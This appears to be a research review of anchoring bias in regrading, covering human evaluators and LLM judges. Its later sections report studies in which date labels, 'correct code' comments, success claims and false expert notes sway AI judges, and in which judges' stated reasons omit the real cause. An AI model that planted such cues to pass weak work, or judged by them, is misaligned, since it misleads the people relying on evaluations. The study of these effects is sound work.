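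So reading about earlier work usually draws the new rating towards it, while watching earlier work often pushes the rating away. The evidence for the effect of watching is weak, because Malouff's graders watched the earlier work and their ratings still moved towards it, as did those of the gymnastics judges who saw the same gymnast perform a move twice. In the clinical experiments, the judges also watched a different trainee, whereas written information nearly always concerned the person they were about to judge. Contrast may therefore be partly due to the change of person. The 1985 lectures are the best evidence that it can occur when the person stays the same, but they lacked a baseline. Better-matched cases are needed to test whether numbers and labels pull a score towards them while work the judge has seen pushes it away.

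### Passing on a trainee's record

Hospitals face a similar problem when a trainee changes supervisors. In a "learner handover", the old supervisor tells the new one about the trainee's strengths and weaknesses. The new supervisor can then teach what the trainee most needs to learn and watch for risks to patients, but may also judge the trainee by the report.

A very short report can be enough to shift scores. *The Power of One Word to Paint a Halo or a Horn* (2023) describes an experiment in which medical educators at a national conference watched a film of a trainee with a patient. Beforehand, a randomly chosen statement suggested that the trainee was either "above-average" or "below-average". Average scores on a 30-point scale were 15.10 with the favourable label and 12.49 with the unfavourable one. No group watched without a label, so the 2.61-point gap could mean that the favourable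 label raised scores, the unfavourable one lowered them, or both. Like a bare verdict on an earlier version of an agent, the label contained no details that the educators could check against the film.

In *How Biased Are You?*, Shaw, Wood and colleagues (2021) used fuller reports. They divided 42 physicians and final-year trainees at the University of Ottawa into groups partly at random, taking gender, speciality and experience into account. The groups received a positive report, a negative report or none, and then rated six filmed encounters on a standard form with a nine-point scale. Ratings averaged 5.97 after positive reports and 5.29 after negative ones (d = 0.81). Of the 28 raters with a report who answered questions afterwards, half believed that the report had not influenced them, and 22 had guessed the purpose of the study, so knowing about the possible bias did not prevent it.

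Such an effect might fade once the supervisor has seen enough of the trainee. In a 1991 experiment by Hanges and colleagues, psychology students read a favourable or unfavourable account of an imaginary employee, then nine short descriptions of work of the opposite quality. Their first rating moved towards the initial account, but the influence had gone by the fourth rating. Humphrey-Murto, D’Aoust and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern among physicians in *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*. They recruited 57 raters at five Canadian universities, 19 for each condition, and allocated them in small groups, partly at random. All the raters watched films of the same actor playing the same trainee in five cases, and saw the report once, before the first film.

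There was nothing to fade. The average ratings on the same nine-point scale were as follows.

| Film | Positive report | No report | Negative report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.79 | 6.83 | 7.14 |
| 2 | 5.16 | 4.89 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 6.38 | 6.47 | 6.41 |
| 4 | 5.70 | 5.46 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 5.95 | 5.83 | 6.50 |
| All five | 6.00 | 5.90 | 6.28 |

The overall differences were not significant, but they leaned towards contrast, with the highest average after the negative report. The report also did not significantly change the raters' overall judgments of how much supervision the trainee needed. The only sign of assimilation was in the written feedback on the first film, which was more favourable from raters given the positive report.

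Humphrey-Murto and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference as large as the 0.68 points that Shaw and colleagues had found. They estimate that detecting the small differences they observed would have required nearly 200 raters per group. The result is still informative, because the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.0 to +0.4 points for the difference between positive and negative reports, where a positive value means assimilation. This interval is compatible with a modest pull towards the report, but not with one as strong as in the Ottawa study.

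Several features of the trial could explain the difference. The researchers intended all five performances to be average, but the raters thought the first was strong and may have judged the rest against it. About a quarter of those who received a report did not find it credible, mostly because it did not match what they saw. Only 29% guessed the purpose of the study, compared with 78% in Ottawa, so the raters in the 2025 trial had less reason to correct for the report deliberately. A 2021 randomised study by Dory and colleagues also found no effect on ratings, but its reports mentioned only minor weaknesses. The 2025 reports described a trainee who was either strong or weak in every respect, so mild wording cannot explain that trial's null result.

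Films also leave out the effect a report could have on the tasks a trainee is given. In interviews for other research, supervisors said they would trust a trainee with less after hearing something negative about them. On a ward, such a trainee might get only simple tasks, so the supervisor would never see the performance that could have proved the report wrong.

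## Peer reviewers who know a paper's past

Authors often revise a rejected scientific paper and submit it elsewhere, where new reviewers judge the later version. Reviewing a resubmitted paper is more like regrading an AI agent than most of the cases in sport and marking are, because both versions come from the same authors and tackle the same problem. Researchers have run randomised trials in which reviewers received a notice of an earlier rejection, saw a flawed version before the corrected one, or read scores that supposedly came from colleagues.

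### A notice of earlier rejection

Computer science conferences, which publish much of the field's best work, now receive more papers than their experienced reviewers can handle. Several have therefore asked authors to declare earlier rejections, partly to discourage them from resubmitting unchanged papers. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether such a declaration changes the reviews.

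The researchers collected 19 machine-learning papers that no conference or journal had yet accepted, and recruited reviewers mainly from five large American universities. The invitation said that ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, was looking for new reviewers and would invite people who wrote a good review of one paper. This was true, and 52 participants later received invitations, but the exercise also had a second purpose that participants weren't told about. Each paper had a short author checklist on its first page. For a random half of the reviewers, the checklist only mentioned whether the authors had submitted their code. For the other half, it added that NeurIPS 2019, another leading conference, had rejected the paper. This notice looked like routine paperwork, and it appeared on the same paper for some reviewers but not others.

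Of the 187 people who received a paper, 134 returned a review. The researchers excluded one person who had rejected a paper for its length in a one-line review, leaving 65 reviewers who had seen the notice and 68 who had not. The researchers did not assume that the notice would lower scores, since a reviewer might expect a rejected paper to have improved through revision.

For each paper i, let T_i be its average score from reviewers who saw the notice and C_i its average from those who did not. The test statistic is the mean difference across papers:

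τ = (1/19) Σ (T_i − C_i)

Each difference compares reviews of the same paper, so it doesn't matter if some papers are better than others. Stelmakh and colleagues used a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a τ this large. They shuffled the labels "notice" and "no notice" among each paper's reviewers 10,000 times and recalculated τ after each shuffle.

| Score | Scale | Shift with the notice | 95% interval | p-value |
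|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1–10 | −0.78 | −1.30 to −0.24 | 0.036 |
| Quality | 1–5 | −0.46 | −0.69 to −0.23 | 0.005 |
| Clarity | 1–5 | −0.44 | −0.68 to −0.19 | 0.022 |
| Significance | 1–5 | −0.36 | −0.61 to −0.10 | 0.037 |
| Originality | 1–5 | −0.21 | −0.40 to −0.03 | 0.105 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 1–5 | −0.01 | −0.20 to 0.17 | 0.902 |

The notice pulled scores towards the earlier verdict, which is assimilation. Even the score for clarity fell, although reviewers could see how well the paper was written. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they come from resampling only the three or four reviews that each paper received in each group. For originality, the interval excludes zero even though the effect is not significant in the permutation test. A p-value of 0.036 for the overall score would correspond to an interval of roughly −1.5 to −0.05. It is therefore fairly certain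 that the notice lowered the overall score, but unclear by how much.

Small changes in a paper's review scores can sharply change its chance of acceptance at a selective conference. Stelmakh and colleagues cite data from ICML 2012, where papers averaging 2.67 on a four-point scale were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33. With three reviewers, that is a difference of one point in one review. Some of the gap in acceptance rates must reflect real differences between the papers.

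The notice gave reviewers who believed it some reason to mark the paper down. But a rejection is weak evidence of low quality, because leading computer science conferences accept only 15–25% of submissions, according to Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*. If a conference accepted exactly the best fifth of its submissions, and their quality followed a bell curve, the rejected papers would average only 0.35 standard deviations below the whole pool. A shift of 0.78 points would then be justified only if the standard deviation of quality were about 2.2 points on the ten-point scale. Real conferences choose less accurately, and the reviewers had also read the paper, so the notice deserved even less weight. The reviewers probably overreacted, though a shift near the small end of the interval could be reasonable.

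The participants were master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates, who make up a large part of the real reviewer pool. About a third of NeurIPS 2016 reviewers were graduate students, and Stelmakh and colleagues estimate that a similar share of ICML 2020 reviewers were fairly junior. The participants also seem to have taken the task seriously. Their reviews were longer than typical ICML reviews, and those who went on to review for the conference received slightly better ratings from its senior organisers than other reviewers did. The study doesn't show how senior reviewers would respond. They may trust their own reading more, but expert gymnastics judges were influenced by their memories about as much as novices were.

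The trial also cannot separate the effect of learning that a paper was rejected from the effect of learning that it was revised. Every group that learned the paper was a new version also learned that a conference had rejected the old one. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of prior scores than about the effect of labeling a paper as revised.

### A fault corrected after the first score

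At many conferences, reviewers submit a first score, the authors reply, and the reviewers may then change their scores. Scores changed after the reply in only 9.8% of reviews at NeurIPS 2016 and 13% at ACL 2018, a conference on language processing. Authors often complain that reviewers cling to their first opinion.

Such figures are inconclusive, because a weak reply gives no reason to change a score. Liu and colleagues therefore set up a case in which the paper had definitely improved. They wrote a fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping sites, and recruited 108 computer scientists, nearly all of them doctoral students, to review it in individual half-hour video calls. The main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group of 54 saw the working animation, in which the rating climbed from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other 54 saw it frozen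 on its first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23.

Participants thought the study was about new media in scientific papers, and the review form asked for comments on any animated figures. Those with the frozen graph answered that they had seen none. The experimenter pretended to be surprised, secretly replaced the web page with the working version and asked them to reload it. They could then revise any part of their review. Because the problem looked like a technical fault, reviewers had no reason to punish the authors for a careless first version. Nobody identified the real purpose of the study.

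If the first impression held the scores down, the revised scores should be lower than the control group's. The averages were as follows.

| | Frozen graph, first score | Same reviewers after the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

"Evaluation" measures how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, so it should respond most to the graph. The flawed version clearly lowered this score (p = 0.0096) and probably lowered the overall score (p = 0.058). After the correction, neither score differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.61 for both). The probability that a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half, was 0.50 for the overall score and 0.49 for Evaluation (0.5 means no difference). The scores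 for significance, novelty, soundness and clarity also showed no sign of anchoring.

The evidence that the reviewers removed at least part of the flaw's effect is much stronger for Evaluation than for the overall score. For Evaluation, the 95% interval for that probability after the correction runs from 0.38 to 0.59, which excludes the 0.64 measured before it. For the overall score, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes the original 0.59.

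The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion. Liu and colleagues explain in their 2023 preprint that they planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the overall score, but that scores varied more than expected. Given that variation, the standard formula gives a detectable difference of about 0.7 points, while the frozen graph had lowered the overall score by only 0.52. The trial could easily have missed anchoring even if no reviewer had changed the overall score. The best estimate is still encouraging, since the reviewers closed about three-quarters of the gap.

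Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, nine by one point and six by two, and 28 changed no scores at all. A low rate of change, even after a real improvement, is therefore poor evidence of anchoring. The same caution applies to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), a study of how astronomers review each other's proposals for a large telescope array. Of 842 reviewers who chose to see their colleagues' comments, only 351 submitted any changes, but the rest may have found no reason to change their minds.

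Less certain reviewers might rely more on a first impression. Among the 13 reviewers in each group who reported low confidence, the revised overall scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 in the control group. Among confident reviewers, both groups averaged 6.00. Liu and colleagues treat this as a lead for later research because so few reviewers reported low confidence.

This trial is the nearest human test of a judge who learns that a fault has been fixed, but its conditions were unusually favourable to avoiding anchoring. The reviewers could see the corrected result, whereas an LLM judge that reads "the login bug is now fixed" may have only the claim. The fault was also nobody's mistake, while an agent's faults are normally its own, and a judge may still hold them against the agent after they are fixed. Finally, the reviewers worked in private. Liu et al. suggest that people may defend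 their first score more firmly when colleagues can see it. If so, the trial would underestimate anchoring at a real conference.

### Scores attributed to other reviewers

Reviewers also learn what others thought of the same work. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, studied this in a real competition for small research awards. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools to review 47 proposals for using computational methods on health problems. Reviewers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, then saw an invented range, such as "2–5", presented as other reviewers' scores. The researchers randomly set this range above or below the reviewer's own score, except that reviewers with very high scores always saw a lower range and those with very low scores always saw a higher one. The awards depended only on the first scores.

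Reviewers changed their scores in 47.1% of these reviews, usually by one point, and in all but one case they moved towards the invented scores. In a control group of 30 reviews, reviewers saw only their own scores again and changed none of them, so the opportunity to reconsider does not explain the changes.

If the other scores had been genuine, moving towards them would usually have been sensible. Teplitskiy and colleagues use the same kind of weighted average that can be used to work out how much weight a judge should give history. When two opinions are equally reliable, the best estimate is halfway between them. The midpoint of the invented range was on average 2.75 points from the reviewer's score, so a reviewer who considered it as reliable as their own opinion should have moved about 1.4 points. The average movement across all reviews, including those that did not change, was about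 half a point, so by this standard the reviewers gave the other scores too little weight. However, the experiment had no independent measure of a proposal's quality, so it cannot show whether genuine scores would have made the reviews more accurate.

The stronger objection to such updating is that reviewers lower high scores more often than they raise low ones. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 3 and 7. If each moves one point towards the other, the average remains 5. If only the more favourable reviewer moves, it falls to 4.5, although nobody has learned anything new about the proposal. In the experiment, reviewers who had given one of the two highest scores lowered it 64% of the time, while those who had given one of the two lowest raised it only 24% of the time. The gap was still 28 percentage points after adjusting for differences such as the reviewers' seniority and confidence. Sharing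 scores may therefore move a panel's overall score towards that of its harshest member.

Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men with similar careers. The most cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs 26 points less often than the less cited half. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy says that taking other experts' opinions into account is generally good, but that he worries about the difference between groups. If some people hold their position more firmly without being better judges, their opinions will count for too much.

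Reviewers may also be influenced less by a colleague's argument than by a set of scores. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the first argument in a discussion among ICML reviewers has too much influence on the outcome, and found no evidence that it does (*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, 2023).

Teplitskiy's reviewers had read and scored the proposal before they saw any other opinion, and the invented scores were for the same version. A judge who sees an old score before reading a new version is more like the reviewers who received the rejection notice. Those reviewers had no opinion of their own to defend, and the old verdict may have affected how they read the paper.

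### The case for telling reviewers

Earlier reviews are far more useful to a new reviewer than a bare rejection notice, which is the least useful form of history because it doesn't identify what was wrong. With the reviews, the new reviewer can check whether the authors have fixed the old faults, which saves time and catches authors who have simply resubmitted the paper elsewhere. If any one reviewer misses a subtle error in a proof 60% of the time, three reviewers working independently will all miss it 22% of the time. The error will rarely survive if an earlier reviewer found it and the new ones know where to look.

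Stelmakh and colleagues describe how conferences have disclosed different amounts of a paper's history to different people. EMNLP 2019, a language-processing conference, let authors declare earlier rejections and summarise their changes, but showed this only to senior organisers. AISTATS 2017 also told ordinary reviewers about past rejections. NeurIPS 2020 required authors to declare what they had changed in previously rejected papers. The ICLR conference has made rejected papers and their reviews public on the OpenReview platform since 2017, so later reviewers elsewhere can look them up.

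IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, went further in 2020 and required anyone resubmitting a rejected paper to include the old version, its reviews and a letter explaining the changes. Some authors objected that one bad set of reviews would count against them at later conferences. The programme chair, who followed 200 to 300 papers through the process, reported that the earlier reviews more often helped a paper, because reviewers gave it credit for dealing with past criticism even when they did not much like it. The conference accepted 15.8% of the declared resubmissions and 10.7% of the other papers.

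These rates may reflect better papers rather than any benefit from disclosure, since the resubmissions had already been through a round of review and revision. The rule may also have kept weak resubmissions away. Authors submitted 6,814 abstracts but only 5,147 full papers, and the chair suspected that many had no time to respond to their previous reviews. Still, the report suggests that a detailed history can raise a paper's scores, even though a rejection notice alone lowers them.

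A list of old faults can also narrow a reviewer's attention. The IJCAI chair noticed that a few reviewers judged papers solely on whether the authors had answered the earlier comments. Such a reviewer may accept a paper because every listed fault is fixed, even if the paper has a new fault or was never interesting enough to publish. IJCAI's guidelines already allowed reviewers to reject a paper as too weak even if it addressed all the earlier comments. The combined files that the policy required were also long and confusing, and some cover letters revealed the authors' names.

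Editors seem keener on disclosure than authors. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 45% of editors of general medical journals wanted authors to say whether another journal had rejected their paper, and 24% opposed the idea. ICFP, a programming languages conference, dropped its option to upload old reviews in 2020 because no author had used it the year before. Authors have reason to be wary. Reviewers often disagree about the same paper, so a good paper can be rejected by bad luck, and if the next reviewers see the rejection, another becomes more likely. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore suggest that organisers may prefer to hide the history until reviewers have formed their own opinion.

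Some organisers now send a revised paper back to its earlier reviewers. The language-processing association ACL proposed a shared reviewing system in which a revised paper would usually return to the same editor and reviewers, possibly with the old reviews and the authors' reply attached. That system is ACL Rolling Review, and its *Peer review process participants* encourages reviewers to agree to review resubmissions so that authors receive continuous feedback. A returning reviewer is best placed to check the changes, but also has an earlier verdict to defend. For its 2026 meeting, ESWC, a conference on web data, set up a separate route for papers already reviewed by a related conference. Under this route, the earlier reviews are passed on and authors must submit a letter describing their changes.

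## LLM judges told that an answer is revised, newer or already fixed

Reviewers who saw a rejection notice learned both that a conference had rejected the paper and that they might be reading a revised version. Experiments with LLM judges can separate the effects of these two facts, because a researcher can submit the same text repeatedly and change only the label. The experiment that gave this kind of bias its name did not do this, and its results are weaker than the name suggests.

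### Refinement-aware bias

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judge models for twelve biases. One was "refinement-aware bias", a change in score when the judge is told that an answer is a refined version. Newer models have since replaced all six judges, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

The test used 500 questions, mostly on general knowledge. A model answered each question and was then asked to polish its answer. The judge scored, from 1 to 10, the first answer, the polished answer alone, and the polished answer with the conversation that produced it. The polished answers received these average scores.

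| Judge | Without history | With history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Claude-3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

When the judges saw an answer's history, four of their averages rose slightly and two fell by more, so the mean change across the six judges is almost exactly zero. In their discussion, however, Ye and colleagues write that the judge "consistently scored refined answers higher". This fits their worked example, in which GPT-4o gave a first answer 6 points, the polished answer 7, and the polished answer with its history 8. But GPT-4o is one of the two judges whose average fell. If the claim only means that polished answers scored higher than first answers, it doesn't describe a bias, because polishing is supposed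 to improve answers.

The paper's error measure makes the disagreement between judges hard to notice. With y for the score without history and y′ for the score with it, the measure is

error = |1 − y/y′|

The formula takes an absolute value, so it hides whether a judge's score rose or fell. GPT-4o's fall is reported as an error of 3.33% and Claude-3.5's rise as an error of 2.17%, which makes the two judges appear to have the same fault to different degrees. A later version of the formula keeps the sign.

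Some of the changes may also be due to chance. The table has no margins of error, but if the change for a single answer typically varied by 1.5 points, an average over 500 answers would be uncertain by about 0.13 points either way. The rises for GLM-4 and Qwen2 would fall within that margin.

A larger problem is that the history included the old answer, so the judge could see how much the revision had improved it as well as that it was a revision. A higher score could therefore come from contrast with a weaker draft or from rewarding the effort of revising, and the scores alone don't show which. The prompt also mentioned a high-quality reference answer that it did not contain. In the worked example, GPT-4o wrote that the polished answer did not exceed "the reference answer", so it may have taken the first draft for the reference. Each model also seems to have scored its own answers, so differences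 between the rows of the table may come from the answers as much as from the judges.

A cleaner test keeps the text the same and adds only the information that it is a revision. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this in one condition of their experiment on prior scores, and GPT-4.1's average score for a single piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.80.

### Answers labelled as old or new

Experiments with date labels keep the text fixed. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. Six judge models each compared every pair twice, choosing the better text and giving a brief reason. The researchers added invented dates after the texts. In the first comparison, they labelled the first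 text as written recently (in 2025) and the second as written a long time ago (in 1950). They swapped the labels for the second comparison.

The researchers report two measures. They define the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that change when the labels change places, but the figures in their tables are a net difference:

shift = (share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text when it has the "2025" label) − (the same share when it has the "1950" label)

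*The Silent Judge*, an earlier workshop paper (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the percentages behind one of these figures. GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when it was labelled as dating from 2025 and in 42% when it was labelled as dating from 1950, a shift of 30 points. At least 30% of verdicts therefore changed, and the proportion could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 35 verdicts in 100 had followed the "2025" label and 5 had moved the other way, 40 would have changed, but the shift would still be 30 points.

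The second measure, the cue acknowledgment rate, is the share of written reasons that explicitly mention the label. Results for five of the judges follow, with shifts in percentage points.

| Judge | ELI5: shift | ELI5: label mentioned | LitBench: shift | LitBench: label mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
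| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on the stories, at 71 points, and never mentioned the dates in either collection.

All these shifts favour the text with the newer date. The same study also tested labels for the author's gender, which produced shifts between −6 and +4 points with no clear pattern. That range gives a rough idea of how large a shift could arise by chance. Gemini's 9-point shift on the stories is not far outside it, but most of the other date effects are well beyond it.

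Some preference for the newer answer is reasonable for factual questions, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. A careful judge might also have noticed that a Reddit answer about smartphones could not be that old. Dates are a weaker reason to prefer one story over another, because a story's quality does not decline with age, but Claude 3 Haiku's choice between two stories still depended mostly on them.

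The labels "1950" and "2025" are also a far stronger cue than "version 1" and "version 2". A date of 1950 suggests obsolete facts and an old-fashioned style. Two versions of an agent's report may be only ten minutes apart, and the higher number suggests instead that somebody has tried to improve the work. Neither paper tested version numbers. Their results make it plausible that a judge would favour the version it believes to be newer, but they don't show how large that effect would be.

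### Why the judge's reasons do not reveal the influence

A judge's explanations may not reveal that a label is distorting its verdicts. On ELI5, at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts depended on the dates, but none of its explanations mentioned them. In the 2025 paper, the explanations from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not mention a label in any condition. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

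The order of the output offers a partial explanation. The prompt asked for the number of the better text first and the reason second. A language model generates its output from beginning to end, so it had already given its verdict when it wrote the reason and could only defend that choice. Most pairs of competent answers also differ in several ways, so the model can nearly always find some real merit to cite in favour of either one. Asking for the reasoning first may not solve the problem. Marioriyad and colleagues cite other research in which models followed hints in a prompt without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning.

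Mentioning a label does not prevent it from affecting the verdict. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates in about half of their ELI5 reasons, yet their verdicts shifted as much as those of judges that did not mention them. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its ELI5 reasons, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. A judge's stated reasons therefore don't reliably show whether a label influenced its verdict, which can only be determined by swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts.

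### Claims that code is correct or fixed

A judge that only reads code often cannot tell whether it works. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that some patches have to be run before anyone can verify them. Without the results of a run, the judge relies on its prior beliefs, and a claim that the fault is fixed may count for more than it should.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this claim in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They collected human-written programs from beginners' programming contests, with 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages. They removed all existing comments and inserted the comment "correct code" at the top of every program, whether or not it was correct. The judges received the task description and the code, but no tests or reference solution. The table shows how often four of the six judges accepted the Python programs.

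| Judge | Correct programs, no comment | Correct programs, with comment | Wrong programs, no comment | Wrong programs, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

Two words raised the acceptance of wrong programs by 12 to 25 points. The increase was 7 to 24 points in C++, Java and JavaScript.

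The comment mostly made the judges more lenient, without making them much worse at telling good programs from bad ones. Averaged over correct and wrong programs, GPT-4o's accuracy in Python fell from about 74% to 72%, while Claude's rose from 72% to 74% and Llama's from 66% to 71%. Claude and Llama had been rejecting many correct programs, and the added leniency offset this. The judges did worse on programs that do not work, where a false claim of success matters most. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy could miss this, or even see the comment's effect as an improvement.

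A direct claim about the code affected the judges much more than praise for its author. Across the same four judges and languages, a comment implying that an expert had written the program never changed accuracy by more than 4.5 points. Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging the Python programs. The comment then raised its acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but still raised its acceptance of correct ones by about 8. Writing the tests lowered Gemini's accuracy on programs without the comment from 72% to 67%.

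Unlike "Correct code", the claim "the login bug is now fixed" reveals that an earlier version was faulty, which might make a judge suspicious, and identifies where the fault was, which might help the judge check. Either could weaken the effect that Moon and colleagues found. Work on automated code review at least points in the same direction as their finding. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that language models generally miss more security faults when told that the code is free of them.

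These results seem to conflict with *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, which found no detectable difference between a coding agent's closing message about the right fault and one about a different fault. If both messages claimed success, as closing messages usually do, the comparison would measure only the effect of including details about the right fault, not the effect of claiming success.

Some evaluators already try to guard against such claims. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the authority their users gave them, instructs its judge to prefer concrete evidence, such as a tool call, to the agent's own claims. Moon's results show why a developer might want this instruction, but not whether a judge will follow it.

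### A false note about a full agent run

The experiments on refined answers, dates and code comments all used short texts or programs. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) used full agent runs, but its note gave a third party's verdict on the run instead of labelling the run as revised or repaired. It therefore offers only indirect evidence of how such labels affect judges.

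The judges received the complete record of a run and tools to inspect files, query databases and run code in the environment where the agent had worked. The runs came from five sets of tasks, including fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) and working in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0). Automatic checks established which runs had succeeded. Each judge first assessed a run three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the run three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

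Across four judge models, the note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts over all five sets. When Sonnet's first verdict was wrong, the note was right, and Sonnet corrected 30% of these errors. Sonnet therefore followed true notes more often than false ones, perhaps because it still gave some weight to the evidence, or because it had been less sure of the verdicts it got wrong.

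Some reversals may be due to chance rather than the note. If a judge assesses a particular run correctly 80% of the time, the majority verdict from three new attempts will be wrong about 10% of the time, even without the note. Chance cannot explain a reversal rate of 40%, but it may account for part of the lower rates.

Even with access to evidence, the judges often found the right answer and then abandoned it. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the run after reading that an expert had found it incomplete. Three language models, including one of the two Claude judges, compared the harmful reversals with the same judge's assessments without the note. They attributed 67–75% of the Claude judges' reversals to this kind of deference. The smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped checking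 too early. The Claude judges also reversed themselves more often when they investigated for longer, although this may be because difficult runs require more investigation and leave more room for doubt.

Brown and colleagues then asked Sonnet which kinds of error a failed run contained, while varying the note. A note asserting that an error was present had much more effect than one asking Sonnet to check for it. A note that named a reviewer but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. Confident wording and an expert source increased an assertion's effect. If revision labels work in the same way, "this is the second version" should have less effect than "the fault is fixed".

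In four of the five sets of tasks, notes that falsely reported failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that falsely reported success. The reverse was true on SWE-bench Verified, where the judge has to decide whether the agent repaired a fault. Brown and colleagues suggest that the records of these runs often contain passing tests, which make it hard to persuade a judge that the repair failed.

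A note in the middle of the run's record had roughly half the effect of the same note in the judge's instructions or at the end of the prompt. An agent's claim to have fixed something may therefore influence the judge less when it appears among hundreds of recorded steps than when a developer's software has copied it into the summary that accompanies the work.

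## LLM judges shown an earlier score

When work is regraded, the judge may see its earlier score. A score is more specific than a revision label, or than the rejection notice that led peer reviewers to mark papers down, because it is a value on the scale the judge is about to use. The judge could give a new score closer to that value even if the earlier score was wrong or had nothing to do with the work.

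### The three-condition experiment

Most of Kapetanovic and colleagues' evidence comes from a test of eight judge models. They first had another model, GPT-5.2, write one answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for "competent but not exceptional" answers and replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. The judges then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

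In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the marking criteria. In another, it also included a note that the answer was a revision. The third condition added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score to that note. The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was always a failing score, as it would be in a workflow where only rejected work is resubmitted.

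The answers never changed and the earlier scores were random, so a judge that graded only the answer would give the same average score in all three conditions.

Each judge scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how much a model's output varies). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a usable score. These scores are not all independent evidence, because repeated scores of one answer show precisely how a judge treats that answer but not how it would treat another. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore reduced the scores to one average effect per task. They calculated 95% intervals by redrawing the tasks at random 10,000 times within each category, which shows how much the result depends on which tasks were chosen.

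Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, with an interval from −1.14 to −0.25. Based on the published figures, treating every call as independent would have given a margin of only about 0.05 points either way, roughly a ninth as wide. The wider interval still applies only to short texts of similar quality written by a single model.

### How far the scores fell

The table compares the condition with a prior score to the condition with no history. Acceptance means a score of at least 4.

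| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
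| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

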